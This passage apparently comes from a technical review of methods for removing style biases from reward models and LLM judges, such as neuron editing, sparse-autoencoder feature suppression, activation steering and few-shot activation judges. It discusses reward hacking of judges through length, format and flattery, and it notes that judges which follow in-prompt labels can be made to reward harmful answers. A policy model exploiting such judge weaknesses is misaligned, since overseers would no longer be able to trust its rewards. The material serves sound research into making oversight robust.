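The choice of m* makes no difference in a linear system, but Pearl points out that it can change the answer in a nonlinear one. Suppose a score is q + 0.5·max(0, m + c − 1), where q and c both measure content and m tracks length. Response A has q = 0.4 and c = 0.6, and response B has q = 0.5 and c = 0.1. With m held at 0, the second term is zero for both, and B wins by 0.5 to 0.4. With m held at 1, A wins by 0.7 to 0.55. The causal argument does not determine which value to use. Shinoda and colleagues used benchmark results to choose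 medians and to reject copying one response's values into the other.

Holding any set of neurons fixed gives a controlled direct effect with respect to those neurons. Treating the result as a style-free score requires two assumptions. The neurons must carry all of style's influence on the score, or some bias will still reach the score by other routes. They must also carry no information about quality, or the edit will remove that information too.

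A correlation supports neither assumption. CIRM borrows its framework from a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, in which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) changed neurons and measured how much the output moved. CIRM picks its neurons without that step. This matters because Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the neurons that encode a grammatical property only partly overlap with those the model uses for it. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated concepts, a problem that *Mechanistic?* (2024) calls polysemanticity.

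### CIRM on the benchmarks

On RewardBench, CIRM raised overall accuracy from 88.96% to 89.13% on GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% on FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues also split the test by whether the better response was longer or shorter. When it was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.93% to 78.02%. The reported percentages fit a subset of 1,210 pairs, so this is a net gain of one pair. FsfairX gained at most about one point on any subset where the better response had less of a feature, and accuracy fell slightly on both models when the better response had fewer paragraphs. A plain length penalty improved FsfairX far more, raising its accuracy to 85.12% when the better response was shorter and to 89.67% overall, though accuracy fell by 1.7 points when the better response was longer.

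*RM-Bench* is a harder test of style bias. It gives each correct and each wrong response in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. In Hard pairs the wrong response has the more elaborate style, in Easy pairs the correct one does, and in Normal pairs the styles match. In the chat questions, concise responses average 40 tokens and detailed ones more than 350. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes the length regression for comparison.

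| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
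| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off, in which accuracy rises on Hard pairs and falls on Easy pairs. Their results support this, but mostly because CIRM changed accuracy so little. On Hard pairs, it gained two points with GRM and lost almost one with FsfairX, perhaps because the search had picked so few neurons for FsfairX. The length penalty had the highest overall accuracy on both models. These benchmarks alone would give a developer little reason to prefer CIRM, although policies trained on its labels did better than one would expect from the scores.

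### Sparse autoencoders

If single neurons mix several concepts, a natural remedy is to edit something more specific. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few items from a very large list, called features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes it as a set of linear probes without known labels. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d z + b_d

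The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is one feature's strength, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. The vector z is much longer than h. For example, the autoencoders in *Llama Scope* (2024) represent activations of 4,096 numbers with up to 131,072 features. Researchers infer each feature's meaning after training, from the texts that activate it.

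Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used these autoencoders to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then strip out the markup while keeping every word. After filtering, 500 pairs remained, divided equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and chat. They ran both versions through the reward model, encoded the activations, and averaged each feature's strength over the tokens. For each feature j, they took the difference between the Markdown and plain versions in every pair, and computed the mean μ and the spread σ of these differences. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 across all features, they ranked the features by

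score = μ / (σ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula rewards consistency heavily. A feature with a rescaled mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.01 scores about 5, while one with a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.4 scores about 2.

SteerRM keeps the ten highest-scoring features that were stronger under Markdown. When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM encodes the activations at the layers that contain these features, sets the ten to zero, decodes the rest, and substitutes the result for the original activations. This adds 10–15% to the computation. Unlike adding a constant vector, this edit removes a feature only where it is active.

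### What SteerRM gained and lost

Sun and colleagues tested six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the change in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| QRM | −6.7 | −2.2 | +7.4 | −0.4 |
| URM | −5.6 | −0.7 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| Base-RM | −4.2 | −1.5 | +3.4 | −0.7 |
| Ins-RM | −3.6 | −0.7 | +6.3 | +0.7 |
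| Tulu | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs. Some loss on Easy pairs is expected, since part of the unedited models' accuracy there came from formatting. Normal pairs better show whether the edit damaged anything else, because both responses have the same style. Accuracy on these pairs fell by only one point on average, and Sun and colleagues call the results largely stable, but all six models lost accuracy. On a seventh reward model, built on Gemma 2, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on Hard pairs and fell by 0.1 on Normal pairs.

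The Hard score is an imperfect measure of Markdown bias because one of its three pairings compares a concise correct response with a longer wrong one, and neither contains Markdown. Removing only the influence of Markdown should not change the result for that pairing, and SteerRM does not report the pairings separately.

Retraining can produce a very similar pattern. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training pair affects a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, reweighted the pairs, and retrained a 9-billion-parameter model. One version gained 10.2 points on Hard pairs and lost 5.6 on Easy ones, almost exactly what SteerRM did to Tulu. Another gained 14.2 and lost 14.0. The first version also lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, a drop that was not apparent from its RM-Bench results. There is no comparable test of SteerRM on a second general benchmark.

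### The test without the autoencoder

To test whether the autoencoder was necessary, Sun and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the Markdown and plain versions at each target layer, then subtracted that average from the activations of every response. Subtracting it just before a linear head would lower every score equally and change no ranking. Subtracting it inside the network reduced the judges' average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Skywork's accuracy was 20.8% on Easy pairs and 81.5% on Hard ones, so its preference for elaborate answers had turned into a strong preference for plain ones.

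Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features, but their test supports a narrower claim. They subtracted the vector at full strength even from plain responses, which had no Markdown signal to remove. They also subtracted it at several layers in turn. Much of the signal at one layer carries over to the next, so this can remove the same signal more than once. Skywork's reversal looks like such an overcorrection. A single-layer projection with a tuned strength would be a fairer comparison. Fein and colleagues' last-layer projection used no autoencoder and did little damage to general accuracy.

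### Features that transfer, with side effects

Suppressing the ten features found on Skywork also raised accuracy on Hard pairs in the other five models, by between 1.3 points (Base-RM) and 28.4 points (Tulu). But Tulu's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal pairs, and average accuracy fell on four of the five models. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models share these features but use them differently, and that Tulu may rely on some of them to judge clarity or structure. Two of the five models, QRM and URM, were built from Skywork reward models, so gains on them are weaker evidence of transfer.

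The selection also depends on having enough pairs. With 50 pairs, only three of the ten features matched the set chosen from 500, and Skywork's average accuracy fell by 3.9 points. With 100 pairs, six matched and average accuracy held up, but the gain on Hard pairs was 1.4 points instead of the 9.2 from 500 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, nine matched and the gain was 6.8 points, so replacing one feature in ten apparently reduced the gain by more than two points.

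### Why SteerRM stops at layer 9

The autoencoders were trained on the base language model, and turning that model into a reward model changes its activations. Sun and colleagues therefore checked how well the autoencoders reconstructed Skywork's activations at each of its 32 layers. The reconstructions were good in layers 0 to 9, but in later layers the error grew by orders of magnitude and the effect on the score became erratic, so they searched for features only in the first ten layers. Most of the top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3, which agrees with the location of CIRM's neurons. Because the search excluded later layers, it cannot show how much Markdown bias arises there.

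They attribute the breakdown to reward-model training. Ordinary tuning seems to do less harm. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared autoencoders from the base and instruction-tuned versions of a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked words. The two worked almost equally well inside the tuned model at every tested layer except the deepest. However, an appendix to *SteerRM* describes reconstruction error and sparsity on the reward model as close to those on the base model. If that holds in the later layers too, part of the problem comes from the autoencoders rather than the reward training.

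Even a good reconstruction leaves something out. Write e = h − ĥ for the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and dⱼ for the direction of feature j. SteerRM's edit is then

h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ − e

with the sum running over the suppressed features at that layer. It deletes the unwanted features, but it also deletes e from every response, with or without Markdown. Subtracting only the sum would avoid this.

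In layers 0 to 9, reconstruction alone moved Skywork's scores by between 0.65 and 1.14 on average. *RM-Bench* reports that URM scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and the same sentence with one crucial word wrong 4.47, a margin of only 0.01. Scales differ between models, and a shift that affects both responses equally cancels out, but an unequal shift could easily reverse the ranking of such a pair. Sun and colleagues do not report an RM-Bench run with reconstruction but no suppressed features, which would separate the effect of reconstruction from that of suppression.

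### What each method needs

CIRM and SteerRM both require someone to suspect a bias first. CIRM also needs a feature that a program can measure, while SteerRM needs one that a language model can add or remove without altering the content, which covers qualities that are hard to count, such as politeness. When Sun and colleagues inserted phrases such as "glad to help" into the wrong answers of 200 mathematics and code pairs, Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

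The two methods use their 500 examples differently. CIRM finds its neurons without labels showing which response is better, but needs those labels to choose k. SteerRM selects its features from synthetic pairs without such labels, but needs an autoencoder for the model family. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that developers must train a separate autoencoder for each model and layer, which is very expensive, so in practice they depend on published sets. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has added sets for seven Qwen models, all but one trained on base versions, so a reward model built on Qwen would again need a check like the one Sun and colleagues ran. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the features into the judge from the start, but this requires training a new reward model.

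CIRM selects neurons that vary with a style feature, and SteerRM selects features that respond to Markdown. Neither method selects units by their effect on the score. According to work cited in *DSPA* (2026), a feature's causal influence matters for steering, not how often it is active. A selected unit may have no effect on the reward, or it may have a second function that the examples didn't test.

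Two of the features SteerRM identified show how this can happen. One, in layer 1, responds to Markdown headings and code blocks, mainly in software documentation. The other, in layer 3, responds to the asterisks and dashes that mark comments in program code. Suppressing features like these removes some information about a text's content as well as its formatting. Accuracy on code rose for five of the six Llama models but fell for Base-RM, from 58.3% to 56.5%.

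## Turning a few labelled examples into a judge

CIRM and SteerRM remove a bias that someone has already identified. Often, though, a developer has only a few examples with trusted verdicts and wants a judge that can extend those verdicts to new cases. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, by Chai, Mitra and colleagues, builds such a judge from a general language model. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and replaces the activations of some attention heads with averages computed from the examples.

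### From examples to a score

The first step turns each example into a question for the judge. One template shows a single response and asks whether it meets a criterion, and another shows two responses and asks which meets it better. Chai and colleagues run the model on these questions and record each head's output at the last token, just before the verdict. If zₗ(i) is the output of head l on example i, the average over n examples is

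μₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ zₗ(i)

The labels influence this average less than one might expect. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at the end of a question cannot depend on the verdict that follows it. A label can affect the average only if it belongs to a solved example earlier in the same prompt. The paper compares versions with 2 to 12 examples per prompt, which suggests that its prompts included such examples. Averaging also removes most of what is specific to one question. If the better answer comes first half the time, the average should favour neither position and represent the task more than any verdict.

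The labels have a more direct effect on which heads to overwrite. Overwriting too many would erase information about the response, and gradient descent cannot directly make a yes-or-no choice about each head. Chai and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from random trials. In its standard form, each head has a probability of selection pₗ = σ(θₗ). Every step draws a random set of heads, with mₗ = 1 for heads in the set and 0 for the rest, inserts the averages there and measures how well the judge does on labelled examples. If G is the result minus the usual result, the update is

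θₗ ← θₗ + ηG(mₗ − pₗ)

where η is a step size. The factor mₗ − pₗ is the derivative of the draw's log-probability with respect to θₗ, so on average the update follows the gradient of the expected result. Take a head with pₗ = 0.5. If a set that includes it does 0.2 better than usual, θₗ rises by 0.1η. If a set that omits it does 0.2 worse than usual, θₗ also rises by 0.1η. Chai and colleagues ran 600 steps, enough trials for the search to fit some accidents of a small labelled set.

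To score a new response, the judge answers the question about the criterion while the averages are inserted at the chosen heads. The score is the probability of the token "Yes". The inserted values are the same for every response, but they can still change rankings, as a vector added at an earlier layer can.

The published accuracies may not measure this score, because the benchmark prompts in the paper's appendix show both responses and ask for "A" or "B". A judge that compares pairs can label data for DPO, but the reinforcement-learning objective needs a score for each response.

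### Results on RewardBench

The main tests used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. Chai and colleagues used the first 130 pairs in each of RewardBench's four categories for fitting and the rest for testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Safety | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.9 | 88.2 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
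| Prompt with 8 examples | 80.0 | 87.7 | 61.3 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, 130 examples | 77.5 | 92.4 | 59.4 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Edited, 12 examples | 74.3 | 93.9 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 76.1 |
| Edited, 130 examples | 78.0 | 94.7 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 77.2 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 2,465 pairs. On that test, the edit with 130 examples produced 130 more correct verdicts than the plain prompt, 107 of them in reasoning. On Chat Hard, which contains trick questions and subtly wrong answers, the edited judge got five fewer pairs right than the plain prompt, while putting eight examples in the prompt got nine more right. Chat Hard is arguably the most important category for oversight, because optimising a policy tends to produce answers that look better than they are.

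Twelve examples produced most of the overall gain. Accuracy was 76.1% with 12 examples, 76.7% with 20, 76.0% with 40, 76.9% with 80 and 77.2% with 130. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so these results barely show a trend, although Chai and colleagues describe performance as scaling with the number of examples. The comparison with fine-tuning uses a single LoRA setting, with three training passes over the 130 examples.

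The edit may work partly by supplying the format of the task. Without it, scoring by the probability of "Yes" gave 50.1%, no better than guessing, although the same model reached 72.0% when it stated its verdict in text. The model could evidently judge many of these pairs, but the probability of "Yes" did not reflect its judgement. Twelve examples could plausibly fix that without teaching the model anything about quality.

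Results on a benchmark with images were more uneven. Qwen's overall accuracy rose from 66.9% to 69.3%, with the largest gain in safety, from 79.6% to 98.2%. Its accuracy fell from 65.9% to 63.3% on factual correctness and from 59.2% to 56.4% on knowledge. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, got worse in six of the seven categories, but its safety accuracy rose from 4.9% to 81.6%. A judge that is right on only 4.9% of pairs can distinguish the two answers but consistently prefers the wrong one, and a few labels can be enough to reverse that preference. Chai and colleagues suggest that safety is a well-defined task, whereas a few mathematics problems cannot represent geometry, number theory and the other branches of mathematics.

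### Repairing a known bias

Chai and colleagues built the PreferenceHack benchmark to test resistance to reward hacking. Each part covers one bias, with 80 pairs for fitting and 920 for testing. Three text-only parts cover length, format and positivity, and three more apply the same biases to image captions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the biased answer in every pair. For format, it turned a rejected reply into an unhelpful list of three items. For positivity, it rewrote a good answer to be cheerful and flattering, and was told to leave out useful information. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the judge chose the intended answer.

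| Judge | Length | Format | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt only | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen, prompt with 8 examples | 8.7 | 47.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen, edited | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA, prompt only | 14.5 | 44.9 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA, edited | 49.2 | 79.9 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 3.9 | 48.0 | 92.4 |

Editing raised Qwen's score on the length pairs from 1.4% to 78.4%. This is the paper's most striking result, but two simple rules would score higher. The pairs come from Reddit posts, and each contains a short summary by a person, which is always the intended answer, and a repetitive summary of about five sentences. Always choosing the shorter text would score close to 100%, and reversing all of Qwen's original verdicts would score 98.6%. Editing only moved LLaVA from preferring the long summary to choosing almost at random.

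The original verdicts also may not have been errors. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini forbade new facts but did not ask for false ones, so the long summary may be accurate. The judge's prompt tells it to ignore length but also to consider depth and level of detail. GPT-4o's 3.9% may partly reflect a reasonable disagreement about which summary is more useful.

The same model, following the same instructions, injected the same bias into the fitting and test pairs. PreferenceHack therefore measures how well a judge can repair a flaw that the developer has already found and has 80 examples of. That is useful, but it does not test for flaws absent from the examples. The length test also has no pairs in which the longer answer is better, so it cannot detect overcorrection.

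### Reading a verdict out of the activations

Chai and colleagues write averages into the model and let it finish its computation. Another approach leaves the computation unchanged and trains a small classifier on the activations. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with sparse attention vectors, which use fewer than 5% of a model's attention heads. For each head, the method averages the outputs over the examples with each label, then keeps the heads whose averages best separate the examples. On a new input, each of these heads votes for the label whose average is closest to its output.

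This simpler method, which reads the judge's activations without editing them, came close to the edit in Chai and colleagues' tests. On Qwen it scored 74.5% on RewardBench, against 77.2% for the edit, and 73.5% on the length part of PreferenceHack, against 78.4%. Most of the information needed to apply the new labels was therefore already in the unedited activations. The method also leaves the original judge intact for comparison.

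*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reads preferences from a single layer, using about 1,000 labelled pairs for each task. It encodes the last token's activation with a sparse autoencoder and compares how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses. It keeps the 128 features most associated with preferred responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones, then takes the dot product of the original activation with each feature's direction. A small network turns the resulting 256 numbers into a score. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the score agreed with the labels on 94.4% of safety pairs, 90.2% of red-teaming pairs (attempts to provoke harmful answers) and 93.6% of truthfulness pairs.

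The choice of features contributed little to these figures. When Liu and colleagues replaced the selected directions with random ones, accuracy was still 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Almost any 256 projections of the activation kept enough information for the small network to learn the task, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features make a response good.

### Whether the judge follows the labels

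The July 2026 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* describes the method as robust to noisy examples and spurious reward signals, but the 2025 version has no experiment with wrong labels. A judge may be robust in this way because it averages out a few mistakes or because the labels have little effect on it.

The second possibility does occur in judges that receive examples in their prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models to predict one person's preferences from that person's earlier choices. They then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in all the earlier choices, so that they described a person with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. Yet the examples had raised accuracy on one training set from 48% to 97%, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts,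 such as which questions the person had asked.

Their alternative writes the labels into a weight matrix W. Let kᵢ⁺ and kᵢ⁻ be activations inside a layer at the last tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and let dᵢ = kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻. Each labelled pair adds ηv dᵢᵀ to W, where v is a vector derived from the reward head. For a new response with activation k, the layer's output becomes

Wk = W₀k + η(Σᵢ dᵢ·k)v

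This adds v to the output, with a strength that depends on whether the new response resembles the chosen examples more than the rejected ones. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every dᵢ, and so of the whole correction, which changed 78% of previously correct predictions in the experiments. On one test, a half-billion-parameter model reached 75.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 53.3% when the examples were put in the prompt. The update requires no gradients at run time, but Wang and colleagues first had to fine-tune the whole reward model to use it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also makes the label explicit, by giving a transformer the difference between two responses' features along with a label for which one was preferred.

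Training can also make a reward model follow labels in its prompt. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained one on preference data with up to 16 labelled pairs in each prompt. It predicts how likely one response is to win and how much evidence supports that estimate. The training loss includes a penalty that pulls the prediction towards complete uncertainty, with a weight λ/N that shrinks as the number of examples N grows. The probability of the correct choice that minimises the loss is

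μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1, this is 0.917 for one example and 0.994 for 16. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no such limit and keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens.

When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt, this model followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of test pairs. They also reversed only some of the labels and compared the fraction reversed with the fraction of verdicts that followed the reversal. With 32 examples, the two fractions differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.26 for a model trained on the same data with the ordinary loss, so the penalty seems to be important.

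The judge followed reversed labels even though they favoured harmful or dishonest answers, so anyone who can change the examples can change what it rewards. More examples raised its accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.5% with one to 70.8% with 64, but an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% without any examples.

### Training policies with these judges

Chai and colleagues suggest using their scores for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, but the 2025 version of their paper tests neither. GPT-4o-mini wrote PreferenceHack's biased answers by following instructions, and no policy searched for weaknesses in the edited judge.

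Liu and colleagues used SparseRM as a filter when training policies. The policy wrote two answers to each question, one intended to be better than the other. SparseRM discarded the pair if it scored the intended worse answer higher, and DPO trained the policy on the remaining pairs. They repeated this for five rounds and kept the best result. They also tried a judge that used the whole activation instead of the 256 projections. It was slightly more accurate on labelled safety pairs (94.7% against 94.4%), but the resulting policy preferred the safe answer in 78.7% of test pairs, against 79.9% with SparseRM. They attribute this to the difference between the labelled responses and the policy's own. The gap between the two policies is about 12 pairs in 1,000, so it could be chance. Filtering also puts little optimization pressure on a judge, because it never selects the highest-scoring response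 out of many.

Hong and colleagues put their reward model under more optimization pressure by using its scores to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. They gave the reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions as examples. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 50.4% after training with an exact check of the final answer and 51.4% with the ordinary reward model. The advantage over the exact check is 17 problems out of 500, and it disappeared when λ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, with accuracy at 50.2%.

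## Adding a direction to a language-model judge

Overwriting whole attention heads replaces part of a judge's computation. A lighter edit keeps all of it and adds one vector at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Adding a direction at a middle layer can change a judge's rankings, unlike adding one just before a linear reward head. Xu and colleagues used such directions to study how irrelevant cues change a judge's grades. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used them to stop a judge from favouring its own summaries.

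### Seven cues that should not change a grade

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and collected answers from six models. For each of seven kinds of cue, they then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer without changing its factual content. Four of the cues are short labels or notes that give a named source (GPT-4 or GPT-2), the opinion of earlier reviewers, the author's social identity, or whether anyone had revised the answer. The other three change the answer's citations, length or tone.

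A note that most reviewers disliked an answer might be evidence of its quality. To check, the researchers had graduate students compare 250 pairs for each of four cues, including this one. Average ratings were within 0.04 of "equivalent" on a five-point scale, so people who could read the answer gave the cue almost no weight.

Unfavourable cues lowered the average grade from all seven judges, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B) on the ten-point scale. Favourable cues had much smaller effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, which the study examined most closely, a note saying that reviewers disapproved lowered the grade by 1.56 points, while a change of tone lowered it by 0.07. A note saying that reviewers approved also lowered the grade, by 0.46 points, so this judge may react to the presence of a note as well as to its content.

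The seven cues don't include formatting, which may matter more. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared four types of bias in five judges and found that style bias, mostly a preference for Markdown over plain prose, was the largest.

### Fitting the direction to grades that moved

Xu and colleagues examined the activations of three judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. At every layer, they recorded the activation of the last token before the grade and took the difference that the cue made:

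Δh = h(answer with cue) − h(answer without cue)

Many cues left the grade unchanged, so those pairs contained no scoring error to explain. The researchers kept only pairs in which the grade had moved by at least two points in the expected direction. They summarised the differences in several ways and kept three of the summaries for steering. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. The first principal component is the direction along which the differences vary most. The third is the weight vector of a classifier trained to separate clean answers from the most strongly displaced ones.

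These methods agree only in part. The median and the principal component had a cosine of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.65 and 0.60 with the classifier's vector. Those values are far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, yet at a cosine of 0.6, only 36% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The "bias direction" therefore depends noticeably on how a researcher computes it.

A single direction captures only part of the effect. At layer 25 of 32 in Llama, the first principal component accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences, depending on the cue, and the first five together accounted for 83% to 89%. Xu and colleagues steer along one direction, although they describe each bias as a subspace of three to five dimensions.

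Selecting pairs by their outcome also means that the pairs used for an unfavourable cue all share a lower grade. Δh therefore contains whatever the judge uses to represent a low grade, along with its reaction to the cue. *HARVE*'s restriction to fooled pairs similarly tied its directions to the reward head.

### Finding a usable strength

A stronger edit moves the grades further but eventually breaks the judge. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives an example from ordinary text generation, in which researchers steered Gemma-2-9B towards accepting changes to itself. At a steering strength of α = 2, it agreed in fluent English. At α = 10, it repeated one phrase over and over. The model grading the outputs still counted this as the target behaviour, so the researchers added a separate fluency check.

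Xu and colleagues required at least 93% of their judges' outputs to be whole numbers from 1 to 10. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would meet that condition, so they also required the rank correlation between the steered and original grades to be at least as high as the correlation between the original grades and those given with the cue in the text. The search doubled the steering strength α until one of the conditions failed, halved the interval repeatedly to find the boundary, and then looked just below it for the strength that shifted grades the most. The chosen strengths ranged from 2.19 to 75.75 across cues, layers and methods, so a value that suits one edit may have no effect in another or make the judge unusable.

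The ranking condition is loose. Writing the reviewers' disapproval into the text had reduced the rank correlation to 0.51, and the steered judge only had to match that. It reached 0.58, which still allows a lot of reordering.

### Steering both ways

The table shows how far each method moved Llama's grades on clean answers. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points grades would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

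| Unfavourable cue | Cue written in the text | Fitted direction | Directions for other cues | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disapproved | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author is an extremist | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations missing | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Nobody revised the answer | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The fitted directions moved the grades about twice as far as the cues themselves. The search looked for the largest allowed shift, so these figures measure how far the vector can move the grades rather than how closely it imitates the bias. When Xu and colleagues also searched for the most effective wording of each cue, steering still moved the grades 45% to 60% further. A weaker setting imitated the bias more closely. Adding a disapproval vector at layer 15 with α = 5.70 moved the grades by 1.74 points, almost the same as the 1.66 points the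 note moved them.

For the reverse test, they subtracted the vector from answers whose grade a cue had lowered by at least two points. This closed 62% of the gap to the original grades for missing citations, 61% for reviewers' disapproval and 52% for the lack of revision. When they fitted the direction on other answers, the figures were 54%, 51% and 45%. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer without the cue closed only 9% to 15% of the gap.

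Steering was therefore much better than rewriting, but it restored only about half of the points lost to the cue. Since every answer in this group had lost at least two points, a gap of roughly a point or more remained. Requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the original grades reduced the recovery to between 38% and 45%, even without holding answers out.

The reverse test also used information that a working judge would not have, because Xu and colleagues subtracted the vector only from answers they knew a cue had affected. Subtracting it from every answer would probably raise the grades of clean answers too, and if both kinds rose equally, the unfair gap would remain. They present steering as a test of causes, not as a debiasing method, and suggest applying it only when an answer's activation shows the bias.

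### What the controls rule out

Any large disturbance might upset a judge's grading, so the random-direction control adds a random vector of the same length as the fitted one at the same layer. Across six cues, the fitted direction moved the grades about 6 to 11 times as far as the average random one. This rules out general damage, but the test is easy to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it has little effect on whatever the judge uses to set the grade, and any direction the judge does use would move the grades further.

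In the stricter swapped-bias control, Xu and colleagues replaced each cue's vector with those fitted for the other cues. As the table shows, the swapped vectors moved the grades less than half as far as the right vector, but about three to four and a half times as far as a random one. They conclude that each bias's direction is partly shared with the others and partly its own.

The shared part may be nothing more than the low-grade signal that the choice of pairs built in. The location of the largest shifts supports this reading: five of the six occurred at the last layer and the other one layer earlier, where the judge has almost finished its work. If u₃ and u₇ are the output vectors for the grades 3 and 7, the log-odds of a 3 over a 7 are (u₃ − u₇)·h. Adding αv changes them by

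α(u₃ − u₇)·v

This amount is the same for every answer, apart from a final rescaling of the activation. The reverse edits worked best at layers 24 to 29, where more computation remains, but a general direction for high and low grades would also work in reverse.

Such a direction seems to exist. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced how five models rate grammar, similarity, sentiment and other qualities, and found that different rating tasks share components in the middle and late layers. In one example, Gemma-3-12B gave two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3. Moving the output of a single attention head along one fitted direction, unrelated to reviewers, citations or any other bias, raised the rating to 4.

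Feldhus and colleagues also found that how a model turns this shared judgement into an answer depends on the answer format. They copied the shared components' activations from a prompt that had produced a top rating into a classification prompt with a negative answer. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this flipped the label in 99.1% of pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 0.7% for Gemma-3-27B. A developer who tunes an edit on numerical grades therefore cannot assume it will work on yes-or-no verdicts.

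### Predicting when the judge will fail

A direction can be useful without being added to the judge. Xu and colleagues measured how far each activation lay along the fitted directions at every layer, then trained a logistic regression on these measurements to predict whether a cue would lower the grade by at least one point. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random non-failure. The AUC was 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in fitting. A more complex model did better on the benchmarks used in fitting (0.90 against 0.87) but worse on the new ones (0.75 against 0.82).

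GPT-4o-mini, which read only the text, scored about 0.63. This comparison favours the activations, because the regression was trained on this judge's failures while GPT-4o-mini had no training examples. A text classifier trained on the same failures would have shown more clearly what the activations add.

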